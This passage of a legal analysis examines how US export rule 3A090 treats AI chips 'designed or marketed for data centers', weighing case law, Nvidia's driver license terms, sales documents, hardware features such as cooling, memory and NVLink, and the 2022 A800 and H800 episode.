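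Marketing "for" a use also requires intent. As the Court put it, a retailer could hardly market something for a particular use without intending that use. A general advertisement is not data-center marketing just because a data center operator reads it. Marketing need not be public, however. If a sales representative offers a data center operator a discount on 5,000 cards for its servers, that is marketing for data centers, even if games are the only use mentioned on the maker's website.

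The phrase also has no geographic limit. Suppose a manufacturer sells a card to gamers in the United States and offers it to server builders in China. An exporter shipping the card to Vietnam could not safely ignore the Chinese sales campaign just because it took place in another country.

It is harder to settle when the marketing must take place. "Marketed" could mean that the maker is marketing the chip for data centers when the exporter ships it, but then a maker could delete a web page and ship without a license the next day. It could also mean that the maker has ever marketed the chip that way, but then one mistaken brochure could keep a gaming card in 3A090 permanently. It seems reasonable to judge marketing at the time of export but to treat an earlier campaign as continuing until the maker has really stopped selling the chip for that use. The text does not require this compromise,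 so an exporter with a recently rebranded chip has good reason to ask BIS for a formal ruling.

### What counts as a data center

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used "data center" in several rules without clearly saying what counts as one. In October 2024 it created an authorization that lets approved data center operators receive most controlled goods without individual licenses. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* describes the eligible goods as those "necessary for a data center". This program needs a general definition less than 3A090 does, because BIS vets the operators before approving them, whereas an exporter classifying a chip under 3A090 may not have a particular data center in mind.

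The November 2026 rule makes the term "data center" more important, but the Bureau of Industry and Security does not define it in its summary of the new control on data centers. Morrison Foerster reports a description of "linked data centers" as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This helps an operator decide which sites to add together, but not whether a small site is a data center. The rule also amended part 772, which contains the EAR's general definitions, so an exporter should check the current version of that part. A definition limited to the new control would not necessarily apply to the older note. In *Lachman*, Dyk refused to apply the missile definition of "specially designed" to other entries because the agency had labeled that definition as applying only to missile technology.

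Without a binding definition, a court would look to ordinary usage. The South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), a memo for state legislators, uses "data center" for any facility that houses computing infrastructure and notes that definitions vary. It gives size figures for "hyperscale" sites, such as a power draw of 100 megawatts or at least 5,000 servers, but no minimum size for an ordinary data center.

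A university cluster would normally count as a data center. Universities were among the early users of data centers, and nothing in 3A090 exempts research. A cluster in a dedicated machine room is a data center whether the university uses it to train AI models or to simulate the weather.

A cloud gaming site would also count as a data center. Its customers play on their own screens while servers elsewhere run the games and send back the picture. A card designed for those servers is for use in data centers, even though it only draws game graphics. The phrase concerns where a chip is used, not the work it does there, so it covers such a card even if BIS wanted to restrict AI and not games. By contrast, the November 2026 control exempts one kind of work, commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops. BIS can therefore write such an exception, but it did not write one for gaming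 servers in 3A090. Ordinary usage of "data center" also covers sites that have little to do with AI. South Dakota's largest operating data center, for example, is a cryptocurrency mine.

The server closet is the least certain of these examples. A dentist's office may keep one server and a network switch in a cupboard, and few people would call that a data center. But the closet holds the same kind of equipment as a large facility, and the memo's general definition has no size limit that would exclude it. This matters less under the November 2026 control, which begins to apply at a combined TPP of 12 million. Eight RTX 4090s in a closet have a combined TPP of about 42,000, or roughly 0.35 percent of that threshold.

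The exclusion in 3A090 has no such threshold for the site. This usually will not matter, because makers sell the same cards for server closets and large halls, and sale for large halls is enough to settle the classification. But a chip that its maker designed and marketed only for small office servers might qualify for the exclusion if "datacenter" means a dedicated facility. BIS could reply that a buyer can put thousands of these chips in one building, but under *Lachman* a possible use is not enough without a plan for it.

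### Fair warning and proof

A court would probably not strike down the phrase for vagueness. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Supreme Court allowed business regulations to be less precise than other laws, partly because companies can study the rules in advance and ask the authorities what they mean. A challenge to the whole ordinance could succeed only if the ordinance was vague in all its applications. The phrase in 3A090 clearly covers a card like the L4, so a similar challenge would fail. An exporter of chips for office closets would do better to argue that the rule gave no fair warning about that product.

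*Lachman* leaves some room for this argument. A penalty may be unfair if an agency has published conflicting interpretations, or if a rule is so ambiguous that only the agency could explain it and the agency has not done so. Informal statements by officials do not help, however. Commerce officials had told exporters at industry seminars that "specially designed" meant exclusive use, but the court held that the defendants could not rely on those statements and pointed out that they could have asked for a formal opinion. An exporter who hears from a BIS official at a conference that a card is "obviously for gaming" is in much the same position.

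Official decisions can cause a different problem when they stay private. In *United States of America v. Doli Syarief Pulungan*, Easterbrook (2009) reversed the conviction of a man who had tried to send 100 rifle scopes to Indonesia without a license. The State Department's control list covered scopes "manufactured to military specifications". An official testified that the department had decided this model was covered, but would not say what the specifications were or why the scope met them. The trial judge then told the jury to treat the point as settled.

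The Seventh Circuit objected that this amounted to secret law. The published rule described a type of scope and did not name the model, so the government had to prove that the model fit the description. The maker had asked about the model and received an answer in 2003, but no evidence showed that the defendant, Doli Pulungan, knew of that answer. He had hidden the destination because he thought an arms embargo was still in force, though the United States had lifted it two years earlier. The prosecution had conceded that it had to prove he knew the scopes needed a license, and the court held that hiding the destination for this reason did not show that he knew.

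The case's reasoning applies to 3A090 because the exclusion also describes chips without naming models, although the case did not interpret "designed" or the EAR. Suppose BIS tells a chip maker privately that a card is for data centers, and a distributor who knows nothing about the ruling exports it. In a criminal trial, the government could not rely only on BIS's ruling. It would have to prove to the jury that the maker designed or marketed the card for data centers, and that the distributor acted willfully. Exporters have less protection outside criminal law, because BIS can impose civil penalties on those who did not know they were breaking the rules.

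Easterbrook suggested that the State Department could avoid the problem by listing the models it had tested and stating that the list was incomplete. BIS could do the same for 3A090. The list would go out of date quickly, as Easterbrook acknowledged, but it would give distributors something more definite to rely on than the maker's advertising.

### Four hypothetical chips

Each chip below has the same TPP and performance density as the invented chip from earlier, so it is in 3A090.a if it is for data centers and outside 3A090 otherwise.

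| Chip | Designed for data centers? | Marketed for data centers? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for games; a server maker later advertises it | No | Only by the server maker | Outside 3A090 for other exporters; probably inside for the server maker |
| Made for servers; sold only to gamers | Yes | No | In 3A090.a |
| Made for games; its maker's website promotes it for servers after an export | No | Not at the time of export | Outside 3A090 for that export; inside for later ones |
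| Sold with no marketing | Depends on the chip | No | Depends entirely on the design |

The first chip's classification depends on whose marketing counts. If anyone's marketing counted, a small server builder in Taiwan could change a popular gaming chip's classification worldwide by advertising it for data centers, and shops in other countries would have no practical way of knowing. BIS can hardly have intended that. The server builder's own exports are different, because the builder is deliberately selling the chip for data centers. The chip maker's position would also change if it helped with the advertising or wrote special software for the servers, because the result would no longer depend on the actions of an unrelated company.

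The second chip stays in 3A090 because design alone is enough. Selling surplus server chips cheaply to gamers does not change what the maker designed them for. The maker could try to create a new product from the same die by changing the board, memory and software and switching off some of the circuits. Its classification would then depend on whether these changes amounted to a real redesign for gaming or only a new label. If the finished card looked and worked exactly like a gaming card, 3A090 would not cover it under a test based only on its features. Under *Lachman*, it would still be covered if the maker had still planned it for servers and it could work in them.

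The later website does not make the earlier export of the third chip unlawful, since the exporter needed a license only if the rules required one at the time. But a statement in the new text that engineers "built the chip for servers from day one", for example, could be damaging evidence that the chip was designed for data centers all along. The website change may also affect chips already abroad. A distributor who lawfully received the chips in Shanghai could need a license to sell the remaining stock to a customer in Beijing.

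If the maker instead removed an old claim about data centers from its website, an export made before the removal would still need a license. For later exports, the maker would have to show that it had stopped selling the chip to data centers, not just edited its website.

The fourth chip might be one that a company designs for its own use or sells under a private contract. If a cloud company designs a chip for its own servers, the chip is in 3A090.a even though nobody advertised it. A chip that a console maker orders for a games machine is outside 3A090.a. The difficult case is a general-purpose chip from a small company with no brochure and few development records. The chip's features may be the only available evidence, and BIS presumes that certain chips made by foundries are for data centers until someone shows otherwise through an approved route. A private offer to a data center operator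 also counts as marketing, even if no one else sees it.

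## Sales material and driver licenses as evidence of intended use

Most exporters never see a chip maker's development records, but they can see how the maker sells the chip. BIS relies on the same kind of evidence when an exporter uses License Exception NAC.

### The data sheet requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has worded its requirement for design and marketing documents in two ways. On its guidance page *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*, BIS asks for a data sheet or other document on the item's design and marketing, especially on whether the maker designed or marketed it for "datacenter or consumer use". BIS had used the same words in its December 2023 answers to exporters' questions. But when it wrote the requirement into § 740.8 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) in April 2024, it left out "or consumer".

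Unlike the regulation, the guidance is not binding, so an exporter does not have to prove that a card is for consumers. A card made for medical scanners, for example, can qualify even though it is for neither consumers nor data centers. The guidance still suggests how officials sort products, so the exporter of such a card would be wise to explain what the card is for.

The evidence an exporter needs depends on the chip. An exporter sending RTX 4090s to China needs a document showing that the card is not designed or marketed for data centers, because its TPP puts it in 3A090.a. An exporter sending A30s doesn't, because that card is in 3A090.b and qualifies for NAC as a data-center product. Mentioning AI servers in the product description would make the RTX 4090 notification fail but would not affect the A30 notification.

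Exporters of cards that meet the non-datacenter exclusion do not use NAC, so they send BIS nothing. The exporter of an RTX 5080, for example, reads the same sort of sales material and decides alone whether the exclusion applies. BIS therefore doesn't routinely see the documents for the cards whose classification depends most on the phrase "designed or marketed for data centers."

A distributor may have little information about a chip and usually has to rely on what the maker has published. If it does not know the chip's performance density, it can authorize the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ask the designer, although BIS expected to have that figure already in most cases. BIS made no similar offer for the data sheet. It also declined to publish a list of chips eligible for License Exception NAC, because its review considers buyers, uses and quantities as well as the chip.

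### What sales documents contain

A data sheet, often two to four pages long, tells buyers what a product does and what they need to use it. For a card, it normally lists speed at several bit lengths, memory, power draw and connections, and often gives examples of suitable work. The practical details can be better evidence of intended use than the slogans, because customers need them and a maker can't easily leave them out. Nvidia's specifications for the L4 have an entry for servers that hold one to eight of the cards. For its GeForce gaming cards, Nvidia lists the monitor sockets and the size of power supply that a home computer needs.

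Other sales material can support the data sheet or contradict it:

| Material | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Product page or data sheet | Which customers the maker has in mind | The maker can edit it at any time |
| Server certification list | That the maker tested the card in particular servers | Absence from the list proves little |
| Reference design, a blueprint for other companies to build from | That the maker planned a server around the chip | It may use a different card with the same die |
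| Partner's advertisement | That another company offers the card for servers | The maker may have had no part in it |
| Investor report | Which part of the business the maker credits with the sales | It groups many products together |

A certification list is stronger evidence than an advertisement because the maker had to do engineering work to produce it. Suppose a data sheet describes a card as "built for gamers", while the maker's certification list includes a server with eight of these cards. An exporter who sent BIS only the data sheet would mislead the agency, even if every word in it were true.

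Investor reports need more careful reading, because "gaming revenue" in them means revenue from gaming products and is poor evidence that gamers bought those products. In May 2022, Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had failed to tell investors how much cryptocurrency miners had contributed to the growth of its gaming revenue in its 2018 fiscal year. Nvidia neither admitted nor denied the regulator's findings. A statement to investors that data centers were driving demand for a gaming card would be better evidence, though it would prove only that the company knew about the demand.

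Makers and their partners have promoted gaming cards for AI, but this does not necessarily mean they promoted them for data centers. In March 2015 Nvidia launched the GeForce GTX Titan X alongside the DIGITS DevBox, a computer with four of the cards, designed to sit beside a researcher's desk and train neural networks. In June 2024 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds graphics cards around Nvidia's chips, announced a range called AI TOP for training AI models on a desktop computer. The range included a version of the GeForce RTX 4070 Ti Super, which has a TPP of about 2,800 and a performance density of about 7.5.

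Those figures meet the second condition in 3A090.a, so the card's status depends entirely on whether it is designed or marketed for data centers. A desktop computer isn't a data center, so marketing the card for training AI at home should not remove the exclusion. If Gigabyte had offered the same card for server racks, it would have been marketing it for data centers.

A partner's advertising can also affect the classification of whole servers. Under another note to 3A090, a chip that qualifies for the exclusion does not make the computer containing it subject to 4A090 or the .z paragraphs. A company that sells servers full of RTX 5080s could therefore argue that the servers are uncontrolled because the chips are excluded. Its own catalogue would be the best evidence against that argument, because it shows the company offering the chips for use in servers. As with the server builder discussed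 earlier, that marketing probably counts at least for the company's own exports.

### How a maker's claims affect TPP

TPP depends on a chip's theoretical peak speed, and in a technical note to 3A090, the Bureau of Industry and Security made the maker's advertising part of the calculation. The note requires the exporter to use the "maximum value theoretically possible" for the rate of multiply-accumulate operations. This rate "is assumed to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in annual or brochure". In this October 2023 text, "annual" is almost certainly a mistake for "a manual".

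A good reason to use the maker's published figure is that it gives everyone the same starting point, whereas two exporters who tested the same model could arrive at different TPPs. A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it can do in one clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. The circuits fix the operations per cycle, but the clock speed is partly a choice. Many gaming cards run faster than advertised when they are cool, and owners can often raise the speed further.

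Nvidia advertises a top clock speed of 2.52 gigahertz for the RTX 4090 D, which gives a TPP of about 4,707. At 2.57 gigahertz, or 2 percent faster, the TPP would be just over 4,800 and the card would fall under 3A090.a. If Nvidia advertised the higher speed, exporters would have to notify BIS under NAC before shipping the card to China, even if it came off the same production line.

A maker cannot reduce a chip's calculated performance by understating its clock speed in sales material. If it printed 2.4 gigahertz for a chip that it sold to run at 2.57, the exporter would still have to use the theoretical maximum. A distributor who had only the brochure might not realize that the printed speed was too low, but the maker would have no excuse for relying on it.

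Exaggerated marketing claims are harder to deal with. "Assumed" could mean that the maker's claim is final, or that it stands until someone proves it wrong. The second reading seems fairer, because under the first a startup could bring a weak chip under export control by boasting about it. To avoid control under the second reading, though, the startup would have to tell BIS that its brochure was false.

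The note also refers to what the manufacturer claims "for the integrated circuit", which suggests that "manufacturer" means the chip's maker. A board partner that sells a faster version of the card may therefore not be the manufacturer, but its higher speed could still count toward the theoretical maximum. The relevant claim is for dense speed, which is often not the highest number in the brochure.

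### The GeForce driver license

A graphics card is of little use without a driver, and Nvidia licenses its drivers only on certain terms. In clause 2.8 of the license dated February 25, 2025, Nvidia states that software for GeForce and Titan cards "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". GeForce cards are made for gaming, and Titan was an expensive line closely related to them. The license covers Nvidia's drivers generally, but this restriction applies only to those two lines. Like BIS, Nvidia did not define "datacenter".

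The clause is reasonable evidence of how Nvidia markets GeForce cards, because a company that tells every user to keep a card's software out of data centers is not openly offering the card for use there. Nvidia also had the restriction in place by January 2018, more than five years before BIS used the phrase "designed or marketed for use in datacenters", so Nvidia did not write it to influence a classification.

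The GeForce driver license's ban on data center use is much weaker evidence of how Nvidia designed the cards than of how it marketed them. Nvidia would have little reason to forbid data centers to use GeForce software if the cards worked poorly there. Elsewhere in the same agreement, Nvidia warns that it has not tested or certified the software for aircraft, life support and other critical systems where a failure could cause injury or catastrophic damage. It gives no technical reason for excluding data centers.

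The 2018 version of the license is evidence that Nvidia had a commercial motive. It allowed GeForce drivers to be used in data centers for blockchain processing, the calculations behind cryptocurrencies, but forbade other data center work. A card that can run day and night in a cryptocurrency mine is physically suited to data centers. Nvidia sold more expensive cards for AI and scientific computing, and the restriction helped keep those customers from buying the cheaper ones. Miners were less likely to pay for the expensive cards, so Nvidia lost little by making an exception for them.

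The 2025 version of Nvidia's license omits the exception for cryptocurrency mining. The omission now helps GeForce exporters, because a cryptocurrency mine is a data center in the ordinary sense of the word. If Nvidia had kept the exception, the license would have permitted a data center use of cards that exporters were describing as not for data centers.

The license therefore mostly shows how Nvidia divides its market. That is relevant to 3A090, which covers marketing as well as design, but an exporter who relies on the exclusion has to show that the chip was neither designed nor marketed for data centers. Another maker could copy clause 2.8 into the license for a server chip without changing what the chip was designed for.

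The clause probably does little to restrain a buyer abroad. A user who breaks the terms automatically loses the license and must stop using the driver and destroy all copies. Nvidia has to take most disputes to arbitration in Santa Clara County, California. It would first have to find out that a company in Shenzhen was running GeForce cards in a data center, then win the arbitration, then persuade a Chinese court to enforce the award. A large cloud company might obey anyway because it depends on Nvidia for support and future supplies, but a small operator that bought its cards from a shop has much less to lose.

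The restriction also applies to the driver, not the card. A distributor can sell 1,000 GeForce cards to a data center without using any of Nvidia's software, and the buyer could avoid the clause by running them with someone else's driver. The agreement requires users to comply with the EAR, but they have to do that even without a contract. A breach of clause 2.8 also doesn't change the card's classification, because the buyer's use of a card doesn't change what its maker designed or marketed it for.

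### Rewriting the brochure

The main objection to using sales material as evidence is that a company can change it without changing the chip. Suppose a maker sells a card with a TPP of 3,000 and a performance density of 7 to both gamers and small server companies. It then deletes "servers" from its website, adds a clause like Nvidia's to its driver license and ships the same card to China. If those edits change the card's classification, the rule has changed how the maker describes the card but not the computing power the buyer gets.

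Rewording sales material or a driver license arguably cannot remove a card from 3A090 if the maker designed it for data centers, because design alone keeps it there. Rewording can work only for products whose design leaves some doubt about their intended use.

A real withdrawal from the data center market also costs the maker money. Operators who buy thousands of cards want tested servers, guaranteed supplies and engineers to help when something fails. If the maker stops providing these, it loses some of the orders. If it quietly keeps providing them, it creates test reports, price lists, contracts and emails that investigators can compare with the brochure. Older versions of the brochure may also survive in customers' files or web archives.

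Avoiding marketing to data centers loses a chipmaker many more sales when the chip is unfamiliar than when it is famous. A startup that can't talk to data center operators will sell them very few chips. Nvidia doesn't need to explain a new GeForce card, because independent reviewers test it on AI software around its launch and widely used AI programs already support it. An operator in China can decide to buy RTX 5080s without seeing them advertised for data centers. Nvidia therefore loses few sales by keeping quiet, and there may be no sales pitch for investigators to find.

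Sales evidence is useful against makers that pursue data center customers. It does little when data centers buy cards without being marketed to, as many do with the best-known gaming cards.

### The mass market test for encryption products

Sales evidence already affects how strictly the EAR control encryption products. Exporters need a license or a license exception to send most of these products anywhere except Canada. But under the licensing paragraph that the Bureau of Industry and Security reissued in April 2024, a product that meets the "mass market" criteria moves to entry 5A992 or 5D992 and is no longer subject to the special encryption controls.

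The criteria are in a note to the encryption part of the control list. A product generally qualifies if the public can buy it from stock at retail, including by mail, by telephone or online. Customers must be able to install it without much help from the supplier and must not be able to change its encryption easily. They must also be able to learn its price and main functions without consulting the seller. BIS may consider the quantity, sales channels, typical customers and uses, and whether the supplier excludes certain buyers.

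Most of these criteria concern what the seller does, and an outsider can check many of them by trying to buy the product. To turn a specialist product into a retail one, a company must change how it sells the product, which is harder than deleting a word from a brochure. The RTX 4070 Ti would easily meet a similar test for chips. The L4 might not, because its typical buyers are companies with servers.

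Clause 2.8 of the GeForce license restricts use in data centers, which supports the argument under 3A090 that the card is not marketed for them. Under the mass market criteria, the same clause could count against the card, because it would look more like a supplier excluding certain customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also requires a classification request or a self-classification report before it releases many mass market encryption products with key lengths above 64 bits from the stricter controls. The non-datacenter exclusion has no such requirement, so BIS may not learn that a company has relied on it until after the chips have been exported.

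However, the mass market test has a serious weakness for AI chips. Once a good encryption program is on general sale, controlling one more copy achieves very little, because a buyer can use or share the copy it already has. With chips, it matters how many a buyer has. One RTX 5080 in a home computer doesn't concern BIS, but 4,000 in one building might, and both buyers could have bought theirs at retail.

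### Intended use in medical device law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has a problem closer to the one in 3A090. A lamp may be a household product if its maker sells it for reading and a medical device if the maker sells it to treat a skin disease. In a 2020 proposal to revise its rules, the FDA explained that evidence of intended use helps determine whether a product is a drug or device at all, and whether a company intends an approved product for a new use.

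The current rule for devices is 21 CFR 801.4. According to eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), intended use means the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labeling, or their representatives. The FDA can infer that intent from:

- labels, advertisements, and written or spoken statements
- the product's design or composition
- the circumstances in which the company distributes it

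The reference to design in the FDA's list is fairly recent. King & Spalding, a law firm, compared the old and new versions of the almost identical rule for drugs and marked "the design or composition of the article" as an addition. This brought the list closer to "designed or marketed". But the FDA weighs all the evidence together to answer one question about intent, so a product's features can outweigh its advertising, or the reverse. Under 3A090, either design or marketing for data centers is enough, so neither can outweigh the other.

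BIS doesn't have to follow the FDA's rule, but the rule addresses several points that BIS left open. It counts spoken statements by a company's representatives, so a salesperson's promise still counts even if the brochure is carefully worded. It also covers later sellers. A distributor that intends a product for a different use than its supplier did must provide suitable labeling for that use. Applied to chips, this would support judging a server builder by its own advertising.

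According to the eCFR, the FDA does not treat a company as intending a new use for an approved device solely because the company knows that doctors use it that way. By analogy, Nvidia would not be marketing GeForce cards for data centers just by knowing that some data centers buy them. Offering those buyers a special price or helping them install the cards would go beyond knowledge. The analogy is imperfect because the FDA limits this protection to devices it has already authorized or exempted from review, and a new gaming card has usually not been through a comparable process.

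The law firm Skadden (2021) noted that a product's intended use affects FDA enforcement, criminal prosecutions and lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which concerns fraud against the government. It advised manufacturers to be careful with any statement that goes beyond the approved labeling, even a true one. A similarly strict approach to chips could discourage makers from promoting gaming cards to data centers, but might also discourage them from publishing accurate information about how well those cards run AI software.

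A seller's silence about intended use is a bigger problem for BIS than for the FDA. A medical device company generally has to provide labeling suited to the device's intended uses, but a chip maker can sell a card with only a list of specifications and never mention who should buy it.

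## Form factor, cooling and interconnect as evidence of intended use

An exporter can learn a good deal from the card itself, even if the maker publishes only specifications. A data center server holds several cards side by side, cools them with its own fans, runs day and night and usually has no monitor. A gaming computer typically holds one card, which needs its own fans and a port for a screen. Makers build a card for one of these settings, and their design choices are the kind of "objective features" that counted in *Hoffman Estates*. These features are good evidence of how the maker designed the card, but only weak evidence of how the maker marketed it.

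The data in the table below come from Nvidia's datasheets. GDDR is ordinary graphics memory, HBM is high-bandwidth memory and ECC is error correction. Link speed is the speed of the fastest connection to another chip, with both directions added together.

| Product | Sold for | Cooling | Size | Display outputs | Memory | Link speed, GB/s | Maximum power, watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | Gaming | Fans | 2 slots | 4 | 16 GB GDDR | 128 | 360 |
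| RTX 5090 | Gaming | Fans | 2 slots | 4 | 32 GB GDDR | 128 | 575 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition | Workstations | Fans | 2 slots | 4 | 96 GB GDDR, ECC | 128 | 600 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | Servers | No fan | 2 slots | 4 | 96 GB GDDR, ECC | 128 | 600 |
| L4 | Servers | No fan | 1 slot | None | 24 GB GDDR, ECC | 64 | 72 |
| L40S | Servers | No fan | 2 slots | 4 | 48 GB GDDR, ECC | 64 | 350 |
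| H200 NVL | Servers | No fan | 2 slots | None | 141 GB HBM, ECC | 900 | 600 |
| B200 | Servers | No fan | Module | None | 180 GB HBM, ECC | 1,800 | 1,000 |

Five of these products are for servers and three are not. Counting how often each feature matches the product's actual use shows which features are worth relying on, although eight products from one company are not a fair sample.

| Feature | Server products with it, of 5 | Other products with it, of 3 | How easily it can change | Visible from outside? |
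|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fan | 5 | 0 | A buyer can replace the cooler | Yes |
| ECC | 5 | 1 | Often a software setting | No |
| At least 48 GB of memory | 4 | 1 | A skilled workshop can add memory to some cards | No |
| No display outputs | 3 | 0 | A maker can add a socket cheaply | Yes |
| HBM | 2 | 0 | Requires a different chip | No |
| Links of 600 GB/s or more | 2 | 0 | A maker can slow them; a buyer can't add them | Only the connector |

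Most of these features follow from a single decision to build for servers, so an exporter who finds four of them on one card does not have four independent pieces of evidence.

### Cooling, width and power connectors

A passive card has a metal heat sink but no fan, so it relies on the server to push air through it. A powerful passive card would soon overheat in an ordinary desktop computer. A maker that leaves out the fan therefore gives up most other customers, which makes a missing fan the best visible sign of a data-center card. Some fanless cards, such as the board maker Palit's version of the RTX 3050, are made for quiet home computers, but they are far too slow to reach the 3A090 thresholds.

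Some of the most powerful chips use liquid cooling. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the B200 draws up to 1,000 watts as a separate product, and liquid-cooled versions of the related GB200 can draw up to 1,200. Liquid cooling alone is weak evidence that a product is intended for data centers, since some gaming cards use it too. But an inspector can easily tell the two apart, because a gaming card usually comes with a sealed loop and its own small radiator, whereas a data-center product has fittings for pipes that serve a whole rack.

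The presence of a fan is weaker evidence of a card's intended use than the absence of one. Large fans that blow air around inside the case work badly when eight cards sit next to each other, but a blower, which pushes hot air out of the back of the card, works fairly well. Asus and Gigabyte sold two-slot RTX 3090 gaming cards with blowers. Buyers can also change the cooler themselves. In November 2023, technology news sites published photographs of Chinese workshops removing the chips from RTX 4090 gaming cards and soldering them onto new boards with blowers.

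Many RTX 5090s from Nvidia's partners are at least three slots wide, which makes them awkward to fit in a standard server. Nvidia's own version is two slots wide, like most server cards, so a narrow width is very weak evidence that a card was designed for data centers. Gaming cards also tend to have the power connector on the top edge, where the cable may hit a server's lid, while server cards usually have it at the end. But a manufacturer can move the connector at little cost. The L4 has no power connector because it draws so little power that the slot can supply all of it.

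### Socketed modules

Most graphics cards plug into a PCI Express (PCIe) slot, which nearly every desktop computer has. Nvidia's B200 is a flat module that technicians fasten to a special circuit board, usually with seven others. The board supplies power and connects the modules to each other. AMD's strongest AI chips use similar modules that follow an open standard called OAM.

No ordinary home computer has a socket for either kind of module, so the form factor is close to conclusive evidence that the maker designed the product for data centers. An inspector can recognize it at a glance. Nvidia built its server modules for data centers, even though hobbyists use adapters to run old ones in desktop computers.

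A module made for a different socket may have nothing to do with data centers. Nvidia's Jetson T5000, a module for robots, has 128 GB of memory and no fan of its own. Its advertised speed is 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity, so its TPP is 2,070 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,140, which is within the range where the exclusion can apply. A rule that treated every socketed module as a data-center product would wrongly cover the T5000 and fail to cover the four server products in the table that use ordinary slots.

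### Display outputs

A graphics card without display connectors is of little use to gamers. When Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, it explained in a white paper that the chip had no display connectors or ray tracing circuits because it was for servers and data centers. This statement is better evidence of intended use than the missing connectors, because it gives Nvidia's reason for omitting them.

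Server cards often have display outputs. The L40S has four, which Nvidia ships disabled and an administrator can enable with software. Manufacturers save money by using similar boards for several products, so a server card may have display outputs only because a workstation card needed them.

A card without display outputs is not always meant for data centers. Nvidia's A800 40GB Active is a fan-cooled workstation card that has HBM and fast links but no display outputs, so its owner needs a second graphics card to use a monitor. Anyone judging it by three of the features in the table would wrongly class it as a server card. If BIS gave much weight to display outputs, makers could respond by adding a working socket to many server cards for a few dollars. Doing so would cost far more for a chip like the A100, whose die has no display circuits.

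### Memory type, capacity and error correction

HBM consists of memory dies stacked beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of short wires. GDDR chips sit farther away on the circuit board and have fewer connections. The difference affects AI because a chip that generates text has to read much of the model from memory for each new word or fragment. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives a memory bandwidth of 2.0 terabytes per second for the A100, 3.35 for the H100 and 8 for the B200. The RTX 5090, a current gaming card, reaches about 1.8 with GDDR, which is nearly the bandwidth of the leading server chip of 2020.

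HBM is expensive, and few current products outside servers have it. AMD used it in gaming cards, most recently the Radeon VII in 2019, but none of these cards would reach the 3A090 thresholds. The memory type is also hard to change because the processor needs circuits made for it. HBM's main weakness as an indicator is that the L4, the L40S and other cheaper server cards don't have it. To check for HBM, an inspector usually has to remove the heat sink or run the card and read its specifications.

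Memory capacity is useful to data centers because a model has to fit in memory. But the L4, a data center card, has less memory than the RTX 5090, a gaming card, and some desktop machines have far more than either. Schultheis and Alistarh (2025) tested one such machine, Nvidia's DGX Spark, in *LLMQ*, a paper on training language models with cheap hardware. It has 128 GB of memory shared between its processors, though that memory is slow, at about 300 GB per second. Capacity can also change after the sale, since workshops in China have sold RTX 4090s with 48 GB instead of 24.

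Error correction, which detects and repairs bits that flip by accident, is very weak evidence that a card is meant for servers. It matters more to an operator that runs thousands of chips for weeks than to a gamer, who may never notice a wrong pixel, but professional cards commonly have it too. *Serving LLMs in HPC Clusters* (2025) lists it for the RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR, and RTX 4090 owners can switch it on in Nvidia's software.

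### Links between chips

Chips that train a model together sit idle while they wait for each other's results. A PCIe 5.0 slot can carry about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction. Nvidia's own connection, NVLink, is much faster. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 600 gigabytes per second for the A100, 900 for the H100 and H200, and 1,800 for the B200.

These figures add both directions together. *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (Jiang, Glušac and colleagues, 2026) lists the same B200 connection at 900 because it counts only one direction. An exporter who mixed the two conventions could be wrong by a factor of two.

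NVLink has appeared on gaming cards as well as server cards. The RTX 3090 gaming card had a connector for it, with a total speed of about 112 gigabytes per second, but Nvidia left it off the RTX 4090. Very fast links are now strong evidence of a data-center design because they add cost and a home computer with one card cannot use them. Their absence proves little, since the L4 and L40S are data-center cards and have none. An inspector can see an NVLink connector on a card but has to test the card to learn the link's speed.

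### The 2022 threshold and the A800 and H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) once made link speed part of the legal test. The October 2022 text of 3A090 covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second and that also had a performance of 4,800 or more. The transfer rate counted all inputs and outputs in both directions, including PCIe and NVLink, but not connections to volatile memory, the working memory that loses its contents when the power is off. BIS used the maker's highest published figure for both transfer rate and performance.

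The A100 narrowly exceeded both limits. It performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives a total processing performance of 4,992. Its links have a combined speed of 664 gigabytes per second, including 600 from NVLink. BIS appears to have chosen the limits with this chip in mind.

Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with NVLink slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It later slowed the H100 in the same way and sold it as the H800. The word "programmable" meant that a reversible software setting would not have been enough. Nvidia told reporters in November 2022 that no one could program the A800 to exceed the limit.

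| Product | Performance under the 2022 formula | Total link speed, GB/s | Covered by the 2022 test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 464 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 1,028 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 528 | No |
| L40S | 5,864 | 64 | No |
| RTX 4090 | 5,284 | 64 | No |

The H800's performance was more than three times the limit, but the control still didn't cover it. The L40S, which Nvidia released in 2023 specifically for data centers, was also outside the control and needed no modification. The test correctly excluded the RTX 4090, but for a reason that applied equally to the L40S.

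Slower links reduced the value of these chips, though apparently not by enough to stop serious AI work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software its engineers wrote to hide much of the communication time. Later research also reduced the need for fast links. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the RoundPipe training software, running on eight A800s without sending any data over NVLink, achieved between 0.98 and 1.47 times the speed of the best existing systems, which could use NVLink. The result applies to fine-tuning (adjusting an existing model) on a single server.

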